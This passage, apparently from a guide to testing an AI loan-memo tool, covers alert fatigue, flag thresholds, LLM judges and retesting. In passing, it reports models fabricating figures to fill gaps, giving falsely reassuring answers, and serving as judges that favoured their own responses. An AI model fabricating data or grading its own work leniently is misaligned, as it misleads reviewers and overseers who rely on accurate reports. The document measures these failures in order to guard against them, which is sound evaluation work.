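A loan officer who opens all 27 flags will find nothing wrong 19 times. She may then start skipping flags, a problem called *alert fatigue*. Most of the evidence on it comes from hospital software that warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of these alerts. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) puts the rate at 90%, even after adjustments that greatly reduced the number of alerts.

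A high override rate alone doesn't show that people are being careless, because overriding a false alert is the right response. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that doctors at one hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about "very severe" interactions. Pharmacists reviewed some of these decisions and made a recommendation in only 3.2% of the reviewed cases. A single type of drug combination triggered about half of the alerts. In O'Sullivan and colleagues' review, the share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%.

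There is other evidence that too many alerts do harm. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review covering 48 studies of alerts, reports that staff ignored alarms that could have meant a patient was getting worse, and sometimes switched alarms off. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites a study in which clinicians' acceptance of alerts fell by about 30% with each additional alert during a visit.

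Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two possible causes of alert fatigue. People may have too much to process, or they may stop responding to an alert they have seen many times. The remedy for too much information is to put fewer flags on each memo, while the remedy for repetition is to take flags that appear on every memo, such as "year founded not checked", off the main list.

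False flags may also make it harder for readers to take in information. *The Performance–Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (2026) reports early signs of this from a small follow-up test in which half of the highlighted judgments were deliberately wrong.

If software acts on flags automatically, false flags can create new errors. Masimov and colleagues' system rewrote every claim it flagged. It still flagged 49 genuine errors in the final answers, and 17 of them came from these rewrites.

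### Setting the threshold

Many detectors give each claim a score, and the designer chooses how high the score must be to trigger a flag. Suppose a stricter setting catches 60% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flags only 2% of the supported ones. If each check takes three minutes, the two settings compare like this:

| | Original setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| True flags | 8 | 6 |
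| False flags | 19 | 3.8 |
| Share of flags that are right | 30% | 61% |
| Unsupported claims missed | 2 | 4 |
| Time spent checking flags | 81 minutes | 29 minutes |

The original setting catches two more unsupported claims but takes about 52 extra minutes, or 26 minutes per claim. It is worth using for claims about bank debt, where an error could do far more harm than the extra time, but not for the year Brennock was founded. The designer can therefore set a different threshold for each line of the memo.

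This comparison assumes that the loan officer checks every flag. If she checks half the flags when most are wrong, but nine in ten when most are right, she will catch four unsupported claims with the original setting and 5.4 with the stricter one. These shares are guesses, but they show how a more sensitive detector can lead her to catch fewer errors.

A threshold can also require several checks to agree. Masimov and colleagues ran their checker with four different search set-ups. Together these flagged 160 distinct claims, of which 59 (37%) were genuine errors. Keeping only the claims that at least three set-ups flagged would leave 75, of which 38 (51%) were errors. The flags would be more reliable, but 21 errors would go unmarked.

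A threshold that works on test files may fail on real ones. Fox and colleagues' checker with the 6.2% false-flag rate scored clinical notes out of 10 and flagged any note that scored below 10. The same rule would have flagged about 44% of the notes from commercial products in which a review panel had found no fault. The bank should set its thresholds using its own loan files.

### Can another model grade the test?

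Code can grade some results without human judgment. If the file has no cash-flow statement but the cash-flow field contains a number, code can count that as a filled gap, as it did for the forms in Usman's test. Prose is harder to grade. Fadurudeen searched the responses for telltale phrases, but this found only 4 of the 57 cases of false reassurance that hand labelling found. The phrase search also made the instruction to admit missing access look highly effective, although the hand labels showed no improvement.

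An LLM judge can do better than a phrase search, but the bank has to compare its verdicts with a person's. Raw agreement can make a judge look better than it is. If 95 of 100 lines are sound, a judge that passes everything will agree with a careful person 95% of the time and catch nothing. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

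A judge that passes everything scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

Mohammadi labelled three samples of 30 answer parts each by hand, without seeing the judge's verdicts. In the first sample, the judge's verdicts matched the hand labels on 28 parts (κ = 0.89). Mohammadi then added a separate verdict for answers that were correct but included an unsupported claim, and agreement in the second sample fell to 18 parts (κ = 0.45). In the third sample, with clearer rules, Claude Haiku 4.5 matched the hand labels on 20 parts and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 matched them on 22.

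Of the 12 disagreements in the second sample, five were Mohammadi's own errors and four were borderline. Mohammadi and the judge could both easily tell whether a part had an answer, but had trouble telling whether the answer was slightly too strong. The bank should therefore measure agreement separately for each kind of fault.

The gap between the models also depended on the judge. With no instruction to stick to the material, Haiku 4.5 handled 54% of the parts correctly and Llama 3.1 8B handled 44%, according to the Haiku judge. The Sonnet judge scored the same responses at 30% and 32%, which is no real difference. Haiku may have favoured its own answers, but it was also a more lenient judge overall.

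Standard metrics can penalise a response for saying that information is missing. RAGAS, a common software package, has a faithfulness score that measures how much of a response the supplied text supports. Mohammadi scored 20 responses with it, and none got full marks, even though Mohammadi considered five of them free of unsupported claims. One reason is that RAGAS counts "I don't have that information" as unsupported, because the sentence isn't in the text. A bank that chose a model by this score could end up with one that doesn't flag missing information.

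### When the judge changes the safety result

Afrasyab's medical study is a larger example of the same problem. Four models each answered 50 of the shortened conversations. A good response acknowledged the missing information, expressed suitable uncertainty or asked a question. The table shows how often the models instead gave a confident answer as if nothing were missing:

| Model | GPT-5.5 as the only judge | Three judges from other companies |
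|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14% | 30% |
| Grok 4.3 | 16% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28% | 33% |

GPT-5.5 came second when it judged itself, but third when other companies' models judged it. Part of the difference arose because GPT-5.5 was the most lenient of the four judges. After Afrasyab adjusted for this, GPT-5.5 still appeared to favour its own answers by about 10 percentage points, although the estimate for this model alone could be due to chance.

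Two independent clinicians and Afrasyab, who is also a doctor, then graded 50 of the responses without knowing which model had written them. The stricter clinician approved 52% and the other 70%, while the four AI judges approved between 66% and 84%. The stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of the responses that all four AI judges had approved. Requiring a unanimous verdict seemed to work better than accepting a tie, but the sample was too small to settle this.

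The two clinicians disagreed on 26% of the responses. This may reflect a real difference in policy, since one doctor might want to ask a question before giving any advice while another would give cautious advice straight away. Loan officers could disagree in the same way about a rough cash-flow estimate shown beside a blank. The bank needs a written rule for such cases before people or an AI can grade them consistently. It should then use an AI judge from a different company than the maker of the tool's model, and have two people label a sample by hand.

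### What to log and when to retest

Once the tool is in use, the bank should keep a record of:

- the versions of the model, the instructions, the form and the detector
- every flag, what the reviewer did about it, and whether it was right
- every blank that a reviewer filled from the file
- errors that the credit committee or a client found later
- the results of checking a random sample of unflagged lines

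A dismissed flag may be correct, so a second person should check some of the dismissals. The sample of unflagged lines is needed because missed errors otherwise appear in the log only if someone happens to find them.

The bank can check more of the lines it is suspicious about, provided that it adjusts for this afterwards. When Masimov and colleagues had a second model review 300 accepted claims, it disputed 11. The doctor checked all 11 and found three wrong, then checked 89 of the other 289 and found two wrong. Simply dividing five errors by 100 claims gives 5%, which is too high because disputed claims were overrepresented. The correct estimate weights each group by its size:

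(11/300) × (3/11) + (289/300) × (2/89) = 3.2%

The bank should rerun the full test whenever it changes the model, the instructions, the form or the software that reads the files. In Usman's test, changing only the form raised GPT-5.5's fabrication rate from almost zero to 100%. The effect of an instruction can also depend on the rest of the prompt. Fadurudeen added one sentence to the basic prompt about what to do when there are no alerts, and false alarms fell from 87.5% to 31.3%. Removing the same sentence from the full prompt raised them only from 0% to 3.1%.

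Some test files should stay hidden from the people who adjust the tool. Fox and colleagues used software to improve the prompt for one of their checkers. The new prompt scored 5.2 percentage points higher than the original on the 20 consultations used to select it, but 2.3 points lower on 47 consultations not used in that process.

A tool can also change when nobody at the bank has touched it. Mohammadi ran one case ten times with the model's randomness set to zero, and nine runs gave the same result. Six days later, three more runs all gave the opposite answer. A short monthly test on the same 20 or 30 files could help the bank notice such a change before the credit committee does.
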